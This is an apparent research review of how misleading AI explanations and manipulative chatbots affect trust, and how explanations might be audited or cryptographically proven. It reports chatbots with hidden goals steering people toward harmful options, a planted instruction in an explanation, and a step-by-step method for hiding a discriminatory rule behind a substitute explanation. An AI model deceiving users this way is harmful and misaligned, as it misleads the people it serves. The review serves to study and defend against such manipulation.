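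The group with the most detail agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others, and went along with 89 percent of its errors, compared with 75 percent. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least detail did. In that group, 12 of 28 people wrote that the predictions might involve a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other two groups. Nobody in the experiment worked out the full rule, and only three people identified part of it.

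The charts probably worked by giving people other explanations for what they saw. A participant who noticed that a Black man had been predicted to fail could also see that his grades were low. The experiment was small, and the groups did not differ significantly when Correll and colleagues asked directly about gender bias, overall bias or ethics. Still, participants probably did mind discrimination, since nearly all the law students who saw the actual rules of Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model refused to trust it.

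### When explanations fail to persuade

Not every misleading explanation works. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard a short clip, and then saw the predictions of an AI system that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations by ChatGPT, each built around a line the researchers had picked at random from the lyrics.

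Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. This difference could easily be due to chance. On average, people in both groups switched in only 8 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations also had less reason to switch, because its members got 70 percent of answers right before seeing any predictions, compared with 63 percent in the other group.

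These participants' comments suggest that they did not see through the explanations. Some explanations included praise for the singer's emotional delivery, and nobody pointed out that this conflicted with what they had read, which was that the AI had information only on the artist, country and lyrics. Of the 23 people who commented, most found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, and only one remarked that they contradicted each other. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust than those who had not. The participants apparently rejected the AI's answers because they preferred their own opinions of the songs.

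People also miss problems because they do not read closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. For some participants, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 percent did not follow the instruction.

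That figure probably overstates how little people read. All of these participants had already chosen the answer the AI suggested, which gave them little reason to study its explanation, and the researchers admit they hid the instruction too well. But people generally spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer, and 45 percent of final decisions took less than five seconds. Manipulation that confirms what people already think may therefore be especially hard to notice.

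Even a quick look at an explanation can persuade people. When the AI disagreed with a participant, the odds that the participant would switch to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent of the time when it was wrong. The explanations made them much more willing to follow the AI but hardly better at judging when to do so.

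AI models that check answers can have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of 14 models. A plausible explanation made them accept more answers, both right and wrong, without clearly improving their ability to tell the two apart. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were hardly affected. Asking a second AI system about a suspicious explanation may therefore help, depending on the system.

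### Who is most susceptible?

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people best, but the studies disagree on this. Fan and colleagues found the largest difference between right and wrong answers when people relied on what they knew. Danry and colleagues found that people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a misleading explanation. They suggest that these people were overconfident. But people rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable.

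General thinking skills did not clearly help. Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of whether they question an intuitive but wrong answer. People who do well on it are usually better at recognising false news, but participants' scores made no significant difference to how far the AI misled them. Experience with AI may help a little. In the experiment on university students, the AI misled experienced students in 32 percent of the cases where they had first been right, and inexperienced students in 40 percent. But the experienced students also ignored the AI slightly more often when it was right, so they may just have been more sceptical.

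In the study by Fan and colleagues, the gap between trust in correct and wrong answers varied with age and education. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones, while those aged 65 and over trusted them 1.07 points less, although this group was small. The gap was about 0.19 points for people without a degree and almost 0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Older and more educated people may have known more of the answers, and the study does not separate this from an ability to see through explanations.

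Fan and colleagues also describe people with high initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable. This group rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61 on average, but rated correct answers 5.78. It was better than the groups with other levels of initial trust at telling right answers from wrong ones, by the researchers' own measure, the trust miscalibration gap. Whether such people are vulnerable depends on how highly they must rate an answer before they act on it. If they act on any answer they rate above 4, they will follow many wrong ones, but if they act only on answers they rate above 5, they may do better than people who distrust everything.

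### Advisers with hidden goals

In all these experiments, the misleading part was an explanation of a single answer. A chatbot can also steer people over a whole conversation, using explanations and other tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

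One agent tried to help the user. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. A third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
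| Found the agent helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8 percent for the helpful agent, but the pattern is the same. The agents with hidden goals led far more people to harmful options, and most of those people still found the agents helpful.

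The agent was no more successful when it used the tactics, but in financial decisions, about twice as many people mentioned an ulterior motive when it did. This difference is uncertain because each group had only about 39 people, but it fits the poor results for flattery in the studies by Fan and colleagues and Masters and colleagues.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may examine advice more carefully when they stand to lose their own money. However, participants knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more alert than they would be at home.

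### Does unnoticed manipulation reduce trust?

The customer of the savings app would find it hard to notice that the app is steering them to Fund A. Few people know enough about funds to question a ranking, and the customer will not find out for years how well their choice performed. The explanation can also cite real returns and an appropriate level of risk in a neutral tone. The customer would be more likely to notice the steering if they had compared charges beforehand, or if the explanation gave a reason unrelated to the choice.

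Customers who do not notice the manipulation have no obvious reason to lose trust, and in these experiments their trust usually did not fall. In the study by Fan and colleagues, three quarters of the answers were wrong, yet participants' general trust in AI hardly changed. About 10 percent moved from "somewhat trust" to neutral, and about 11 percent moved the other way. People trusted a random system more when it gave explanations, trusted a discriminatory model more when it came with irrelevant charts, and wanted to keep the navigation agents that had misled them.

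This does not show that misleading explanations earn more trust than honest ones. People who used the random system or the Eurovision predictor got either a misleading explanation or none, so an honest one might have raised trust just as much. Fan and colleagues did compare wrong answers with correct ones, and people trusted the correct ones slightly more. A provider with a good product may therefore gain little by misleading people. The temptation is greater for a provider whose honest explanation would put customers off, like the owner of the savings app.

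The claim that manipulation destroys trust is therefore plausible only when people discover the manipulation, and the fear of discovery may not deter a company. As a rough illustration, suppose the percentages for financial decisions from Sabour and colleagues held for 100 real customers. An honest adviser would lead 28 of them to a harmful product, and an adviser with a hidden goal would lead 61. Even if all 13 customers who suspected a motive were among those 61 and left, the company would still sell to 48. It would lose money from the manipulation only if many more customers found out later, or if those who noticed warned the rest.

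## What happens to trust when manipulation is revealed?

Some manipulated customers will find out, perhaps because a journalist publishes the app owner's sales tests or a friend asks why they bought such an expensive fund. Nobody seems to have tracked people's trust for months after such a discovery, but several experiments have revealed a system's motives to participants and measured the immediate effect.

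### Live labels on a manipulative adviser

The closest experiment is in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. Participants first rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each person then chose a topic from the statements they doubted or felt unsure about, and had to send the chatbot seven to ten messages. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful view of that topic.

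For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM labelled the manipulation as it happened. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply: emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a tactic. Clicking a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how it might work on the reader and named the hidden goal it might serve. The other 250 used the same chatbot without labels.

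Participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal with labels, compared with 15.3 points without them, a reduction of 78 percent. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the labels did not leave people unsure what to think.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without labels | With labels | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | 0.85 |
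| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | 0.78 |
| It is sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | 0.76 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | 0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

The last column divides each gap by the typical spread of answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 would put the average person with labels below about 80 percent of people without them, and a gap of 0.52 would put that person below about 70 percent.

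People who saw no labels rated the intentions of an adviser working against them at 5 out of 7, which fits the earlier evidence that unnoticed manipulation does not reduce trust. The labels lowered moral ratings more than ratings of capability or the intention to act on the advice. Smith and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Acting on "at least some" of a dishonest adviser's advice is also sensible, since some of it may be sound.

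Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages from the people shown labels, and 40.5 percent showed no resistance. The count must include messages sent before the first warning, because it averages about eight per person and nobody could have sent more than seven after the chatbot's third reply. Roughly three in eight messages came too early to be a reaction to the labels, so the 40.5 percent doesn't measure how often people ignored the warnings.

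When people did push back, they usually disputed the advice rather than the chatbot's motives. Of the 1,927 messages, only 4.6 percent challenged its intentions, and eight told it to stop manipulating.

### Accusation and discovery

DISARM took its labels from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming its tactic and goal. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text of the replies alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them scored between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. A consumer group that wanted to label the savings app this way would need access to the app's instructions or a much better classifier.

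The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the lost trust was due to the chatbot's actual manipulation and how much to the official-looking notice about it. A false notice about an honest chatbot might have reduced trust by a similar amount.

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the manipulation and the hidden goal. Those who had seen no labels then lowered their rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.91 to 3.93, and their intention to act on it from 4.24 to 3.63. Both ratings were still higher than those the people with labels had given before the reveal (3.76 and 3.23), even though the people without labels now knew at least as much as the people with labels had known during the conversation.

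Learning about manipulation afterwards may therefore do less than learning about it at the time. People may have already adopted the view the advice supported, or they may have stayed close to their first answers. Smith and colleagues did not measure belief again after the reveal, so it is unclear whether the 15-point shift disappeared once people knew where it came from. This matters for the savings app because its customers would probably find out only after buying Fund A.

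Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent reduced trust in AI generally, with or without labels. They asked participants about AI assistants in general before the conversation and again at the end.

| Rating of AI assistants in general, from 1 to 7 | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
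| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

The researchers took the second measurement after telling both groups about the manipulation, so it cannot show that exposure alone reduces trust. The people without labels may have trusted AI as much as before until the researchers told them. Part of the decline may also come from spending half an hour on a study of AI advice, and a comparison group with an honest chatbot would have shown whether it did. The declines were small, at no more than 0.57 points. People did not seem to conclude from one dishonest chatbot that others are dishonest too.

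The only clear difference between the groups was in their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, which fell by 0.43 points in the group with labels and by 0.06 points in the group without. Watching the manipulation happen may damage this belief more than hearing about it later.

### What a stated motive does

A company could also state its motive before the conversation begins. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and its method of persuasion, and told it to hide its goal.

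Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with the AI label. The label probably made no difference because at least 98 percent of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI chatbot. Among those who had read the instructions, support rose by 6.3 points.

People's views still shifted after they read that the chatbot had been instructed to deceive them about its purpose. The chatbot relied on facts and evidence, which can be persuasive even when they come from a biased source. People who had read the instructions argued back more, but they did not cut the conversation short. In real life, they could have ignored the campaign altogether.

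The emotional reaction was mild. People who had read the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100. Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. But those who had read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so they seem to have partly blamed the people behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask participants whether they would trust or use the chatbot again.

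DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did ask about future use. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, then tried to persuade them of the consensus among economists. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their political party. A stronger warning added details about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

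On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the stronger warning. Without a warning, 34 percent of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22 percent with the stronger warning. A general caution that AI systems can be biased had no measurable effect, so people apparently reacted to the idea that the chatbot was biased against them in particular.

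People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but their general trust in AI chatbots was only 0.10 standard deviations lower than that of people who read no warning. Their willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again was only 0.20 standard deviations lower.

The warning also did some harm. ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most economists hold, so people who resisted them probably kept a mistaken belief. A competitor could damage an honest savings app in the same way, by telling customers true but irrelevant facts about the app's owner.

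| What people learned | Shift in belief without it | Shift in belief with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tactics and hidden goal, reply by reply | 15.3 out of 100 | 3.3 out of 100 | 78% |
| The chatbot's instructions, before the conversation | 13.1 out of 100 | 6.3 out of 100 | 52% |
| A political slant against their party | 1.20 out of 4 | 0.86 out of 4 | 28% |

The reduction was larger when the information was more specific. But the three experiments used different chatbots, topics and scales, so the differences in their results may have other causes.

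### A trick in plain view

People in these experiments had reason to resent the system, because it was trying to change their minds. Moral trust can also fall when a deception is harmless and fun. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and whisking it away. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that did the same with an imitation cone. They analysed ratings from 90 people, who each experienced one ordinary handover and one with a series of tricks.

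People enjoyed the tricks and rated the robot slightly more competent after them than after the ordinary handover, but also less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The rise in competence was statistically the weakest of these changes, and it was not significant when people who had a short, medium or long routine were analysed separately. The lower ratings for reliability and transparency may reflect the robot's behaviour, since a robot that pulls the cone away is harder to predict. The lower ratings for ethics and benevolence are more surprising, because people risked losing only an imitation ice cream.

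On average, people were willing to pay about as much for ice cream from the robot after the tricks as after the ordinary handover. An experiment that measured only competence or willingness to pay would have missed the loss of moral trust.

### How long does the damage last?

The best evidence on how trust recovers comes from an experiment about trust in people. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game for money. Each round, a participant received 6 dollars and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to 18 dollars, and the partner then decided how much to return.

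The fictitious partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and 9 dollars in every later round, and participants saw its decisions even in rounds when they had kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a handwritten note falsely promising to return 12 dollars. All participants therefore saw the same selfish behaviour, but the partner lied to only half of them.

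Some participants also received a promise or an apology before the third round. Among those who received neither, the deceived and undeceived groups passed their money about equally often in that round. A gap opened later, as the partner kept behaving well. The deceived group was 15 percentage points less likely to pass in the fourth round, 30 points in the fifth and 36 in the sixth. The lies seem to have slowed the recovery of trust more than they deepened the initial loss, as one would expect if it takes many honest dealings to offset one deception. But so few people may have passed in the third round that the lies could not reduce the number much further.

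Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to these choices to estimate where trust would settle. The earnings they report imply that about 89 percent of participants would eventually pass their money to a partner that had only been selfish, and about 52 percent to one that had also lied. They conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. But this conclusion is projected from a few rounds of good behaviour, and the estimated gap of 37 points has a standard error of 17. The participants also had to stay with the same partner, whereas a deceived customer can leave and never see the company improve.

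Promises and apologies did little to restore trust after a lie. A promise to always return 9 dollars raised the chance of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points when the partner had not lied before, but by about 7 points when the partner had. An apology made no significant difference in either case, though it included no explanation and no offer to make up the loss.

Lying raised a partner's earnings at first but lowered them later. Averaged over all the messages that followed, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a selfish partner that did not lie. In the next four rounds, it would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. Altogether, lying gained about $7 and lost about $10. A partner that had to keep playing would therefore have lost money by lying, but a company that sells each customer a single fund would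 keep the gain and avoid most of the loss.

### Apologies, denials and excuses from machines

Most research on repairing trust in machines concerns ordinary failures, such as a robot dropping something. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and finds that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses. Specific explanations do better than a general admission that something went wrong. However, *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the results of trust repair research as mixed and lists possible reasons, including the type of violation and how often it happens.

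Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested how a robot might repair trust after breaking a promise. They had 82 people play a shooting game against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to freeze their spaceship and then froze it. The robot exclaimed, "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" with some players and celebrated with others. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

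In the next round, players could freeze the robot's ship in return, although another option would usually have earned them more points. They were more likely to retaliate if the robot had celebrated than if it had claimed a mistake, and more likely if it had denied the act than if it had apologised.

This differs from the experiment on the accused tax accountant, in which students trusted her more if she denied acting dishonestly than if she apologised. The students had heard only an accusation, while the players had just watched their own ship freeze. A denial may help while there is doubt about what happened, but it adds a second lie once the facts are clear.

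People lose trust when they find out a robot has lied to them, even if the lie was meant to help, according to Kantwon Rogers, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted in SciTechDaily. In 2023, Rogers and colleagues compared different apologies a robot could make after such a lie. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one that also explained the reason for it repaired trust best, according to the news site Rocking Robots.

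Trust may not fully recover even after ordinary failures. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly, and no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust. This may be because the next failure came before trust had time to recover.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) points out that a chatbot's output may not count as an apology if apologising requires beliefs and intentions. The owner of the savings app could avoid this problem by apologising personally, which would also make sense if customers blame the company for the manipulation.

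### Can an explanation repair trust that explanations broke?

Researchers think explanations repair trust by giving people information. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* contrasts this with apologies, which are supposed to work by encouraging forgiveness. An explanation can inform people only if they believe it, and a customer who has just learned that the app's explanations were sales tools has little reason to believe the next one. None of the robots and partners in these repair experiments had used explanations to deceive people, so we have to infer what would happen if they had.

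The less likely a dishonest owner would be to offer the same explanation, the more a new explanation should reassure the customer. Almost any company caught in a scandal will publish one. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 67 percent chance that the owner is dishonest. If 90 percent of honest owners and 80 percent of dishonest ones would publish an explanation, reading it should lower the customer's estimate only to 64 percent.

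A dishonest owner would be less willing than an honest one to refund the 1,900 euros and hand the sales tests to an outside auditor. If 60 percent of honest owners and 10 percent of dishonest ones would do this, the customer's estimate of the chance that the owner is dishonest should fall to 25 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an explanation works better when it comes with something costly or checkable.

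The explanation that restores the most trust can also be another misleading one. Blaming outside factors worked best for Bai and Chen's robot. In the shooting game, the robot's claim to have hit the wrong button reduced retaliation, but the claim was false, because the researchers had programmed the robot to freeze the ship in every game.

The Georgia Tech result seems to suggest the opposite, since explaining the lie helped, but that comparison covers only people who already knew about the lie. An honest account may be the best response once customers have proof, while a false excuse may work better before then. The reason for the deception probably matters too, and a hidden commission is harder to excuse than a comforting lie.

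### Is trust destroyed?

In these experiments, revealing the manipulation damaged the average person's trust but did not destroy it. The damage was greatest to the belief that the adviser is honest and means well. Even so, people who had watched DISARM label the chatbot's manipulation still rated its good intentions at 3.51 out of 7, only about half a point below the midpoint. After the full reveal, they rated their intention to act on at least some of its advice at 2.81, well above the minimum of 1.

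"Destroyed" is probably accurate for some people, even though the averages don't show it. People with labels rated the chatbot's intentions 3.51 on average, with a standard deviation of almost 1.9 points, so some thought its intentions were very bad while others still thought they were good. A company could lose the first group completely and still keep the second.

Real customers might also react more strongly than these participants did. Participants in the chatbot experiments lost no money by following the advice and had not depended on the chatbot for years. Schweitzer and colleagues expect betrayal to do more harm in an established relationship than between strangers. Participants also had to finish the conversation to complete the study, so the experiments could not record whether people would leave and not come back, which is the most direct sign of destroyed trust.

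## Can anyone check that an explanation is honest?

Checking an explanation means asking whether it is faithful to what produced the output, whether it is complete, with every factor that made an important difference, and whether the provider chose it to steer the reader. In the savings app, the claim that Fund A has the lowest charges is unfaithful. The text that cites risk level and past return but not the commission is incomplete. The line about seven in ten customers steers the reader even if it is true. A customer alone can rarely answer any of these questions, and most of the methods available to experts deal with faithfulness.

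### The bouncer problem

Nightclub bouncers who turn people away because of their skin colour will blame something else, such as the person's shoes. Someone who hears only that one reason cannot tell whether the shoes mattered. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that people who receive explanations from a remote AI system are in the same position.

Suppose a bank lends to people born in the country if they earn at least 30,000 euros a year, but to people born abroad only if they earn at least 50,000. Amira comes from abroad and earns 40,000, so the bank refuses her. It can hide the reason in three steps:

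1. Run the real rule, which refuses Amira.
2. Find a rule that ignores birthplace but would also refuse her, such as "Refuse anyone who earns less than 45,000 euros."
3. Explain that rule instead: "We refused your application because you earn less than 45,000 euros."

Amira can confirm that she earns less than 45,000 euros and that this is consistent with a refusal, but she cannot see whether the bank applies the same threshold to other applicants. A bank that really had this threshold would have sent her the same letter, so she cannot tell from the letter whether the explanation is honest.

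Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a provider can always do this for a single decision. In the extreme case, the substitute rule is "Refuse Amira and accept everyone else." The bank will seldom need such a crude rule, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore birthplace would refuse her. Each rule that refuses her can be paired with one that reverses every decision and so accepts her.

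They also give a simple method for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of tests. The provider removes the tests that involve forbidden factors, keeps the branch that the applicant followed, and uses the remaining tree to explain the decision. The explanation is unfaithful, but nothing in it contradicts what the applicant knows.

### What several customers can find out

Amira's friend Ben was born in the country, also earns 40,000 euros, and got a loan. If they compare letters, the 45,000-euro threshold looks false. But the bank could reply that it named only the main reason, and that Ben has been in his job longer. A rule that considers income and time in the job but ignores birthplace could fit both decisions.

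To rule out every excuse of this kind, the testers need two applicants who match on all the permitted factors but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. A model has at least one such pair if its decisions depend on forbidden factors, and none otherwise. Finding one therefore proves that the bank used a forbidden factor. To prove that it didn't, the testers would have to try every combination.

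To see how rare these pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German credit dataset with 24 factors. They treated four of the factors as forbidden, replaced those four values in real profiles with another person's, and counted how often the decision changed.

| Factor replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, by their estimate |
|---|---|---|
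| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

Their estimates of the number of pairs look too high. If each pair has a 4.25 percent chance of being incoherent, about 107 random pairs give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. That is still far more than one applicant could test, because each test would mean applying with invented details. A provider can also block anyone who sends many queries.

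Customers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they have already received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many they would need to test the explanations. A local explanation makes a claim about a region around one customer, for instance that the bank refuses applicants similar to Amira if they earn less than 45,000 euros. Only applicants inside that region can help test the claim. If λ is the share of all applicants in the smallest region that any explanation covers, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

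These regions become tiny when a model uses many factors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d factors in which an explanation that adds up weighted factors must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 20 factors, that is about one case in 1.2 billion. They chose the example to illustrate the difficulty, and explanations of models with few factors can cover regions large enough to check.

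They conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. A group might still catch a lie by luck, since one incoherent pair is enough to expose it. Passing the test would be weak evidence of honesty, because an explanation can match nearly all of a system's decisions and still mislead, as the rule about professionally managed funds did.

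### When provider and customer have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful to doctors using a diagnostic tool but not to an applicant whom a bank has refused. The doctors and the company that built the tool both want correct diagnoses, whereas the applicant is looking for grounds to contest the decision and the bank would prefer not to supply any.

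An applicant can contest a bank's decision or improve the next application only if the bank's explanation is true. But valid methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and an outsider cannot show that the bank chose the wrong one.

Bordt and colleagues tested how much freedom this gives a provider. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On medical data, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for those predictions. They also trained one model on correct cancer diagnoses and another on random ones, and the SHAP charts for the two models were hard to tell apart. A sensible-looking chart therefore does not show that a model has learned anything.

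They accept that the risk of losing trust can keep a provider truthful when it deals with the same people for years, but the bank may never deal with Amira again.

One option is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation method. With the savings app's ranking program, for example, anyone who sees the points table can work out why Fund A came first. A faithful explanation is then easy to produce, but the owner can still show customers only the two factors that favour the sale. Customers would also have to trust that the published table is the one the app uses. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties' interests are opposed.

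Another option is to let an examiner query the system. Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes the provider's explanations useless, because the examiner can test the decisions directly. With a single query, an examiner of the savings app could set Fund A's commission to zero and see its score fall from 72 to 52, below Fund B's 60, which would reveal what the incomplete text left out.

Calling explanations "useless" is slightly overstated. *XAudit* (2022) reports that explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although it does not settle what happens when the explanations are wrong. Customers also need reasons they can act on, and most will never see an examiner's results.

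The examiner could supply those reasons by choosing the explanation method independently of the provider. But different methods would still give conflicting explanations, and a provider can rig a model so that standard methods make it look harmless. With full access to the code and training data, an examiner could also check that the provider had run its method properly. Bordt and colleagues warn that this would take a lot of staff, and that the examiner still could not say which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

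### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Banks usually want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a bank to prove, without revealing its model, that it explained the one it actually used. The method combines two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, is a short code computed from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its decisions. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later substitute a different model that fits the same code. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs.

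For Amira's application, the system would work like this:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its model and fixes the settings of the explanation method.
2. Amira sends her details and a random number. Her number, together with one the bank has already committed to, determines which altered copies of her application the method will test.
3. The bank runs the committed model on these copies, and LIME estimates which factors mattered most near her case.
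4. The bank sends Amira the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly.
5. Amira's computer checks the proof.

This prevents the bank from making decisions with one model and explaining a different one. The shared random number also stops it from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient result.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on income and credit data, using neural networks with only two layers of 16 units each. They also tested a version for customers whose cases are far from the borderline. Every altered copy of such a case may get the same decision, which leaves LIME with no difference in decisions to explain. This version looks for the nearest case it can find with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

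Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, applied the same idea to images. Their system compares satellite photographs to decide whether a landowner has kept enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. If someone disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered and a proof that the map came from the committed model. Esposito and colleagues point out that a provider might manipulate the explanation of even a correct decision, for instance to discredit a decision it dislikes by making the model look biased.

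Proofs for language models take more computing resources because the models are much larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews these requirements. The table includes one of the systems it covers, whose proof covers a single run of a language model but no explanation.

| What the provider proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
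| LIME explanation (Yadav and colleagues) | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds |
| LIME explanation at the nearest opposite decision (Yadav and colleagues) | Two layers of 16 units | 4.85 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Heat map for satellite images (Esposito and colleagues) | At most 23,365 weights | About 2.3 hours on a laptop | About 0.5 seconds |
| One run of a language model (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | Just under 15 minutes | Milliseconds to seconds |

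These times come from different hardware and proof systems, so they are only a rough guide. Proof systems are also getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a newer one from the company Attestable that handles a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens, or word fragments, per second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proving times from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts, which gives statistical assurance instead of a full proof. Another option is to run the model on trusted hardware, which is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer.

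### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME is a good method. LIME approximates a complex model with a simple one, and the approximation can be poor even when the bank computes it correctly. Yadav and colleagues state that faithfulness and stability are separate requirements.

The bank could also commit to a model that it had trained to produce innocent explanations for biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest a proof of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for boosted trees, a type of model that combines many small decision trees. The proof shows that the committed model came from a committed dataset through the stated training procedure, without revealing the model or the dataset. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) addresses the related problem of how someone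 with little computing power could check a developer's claims about which data influenced a model.

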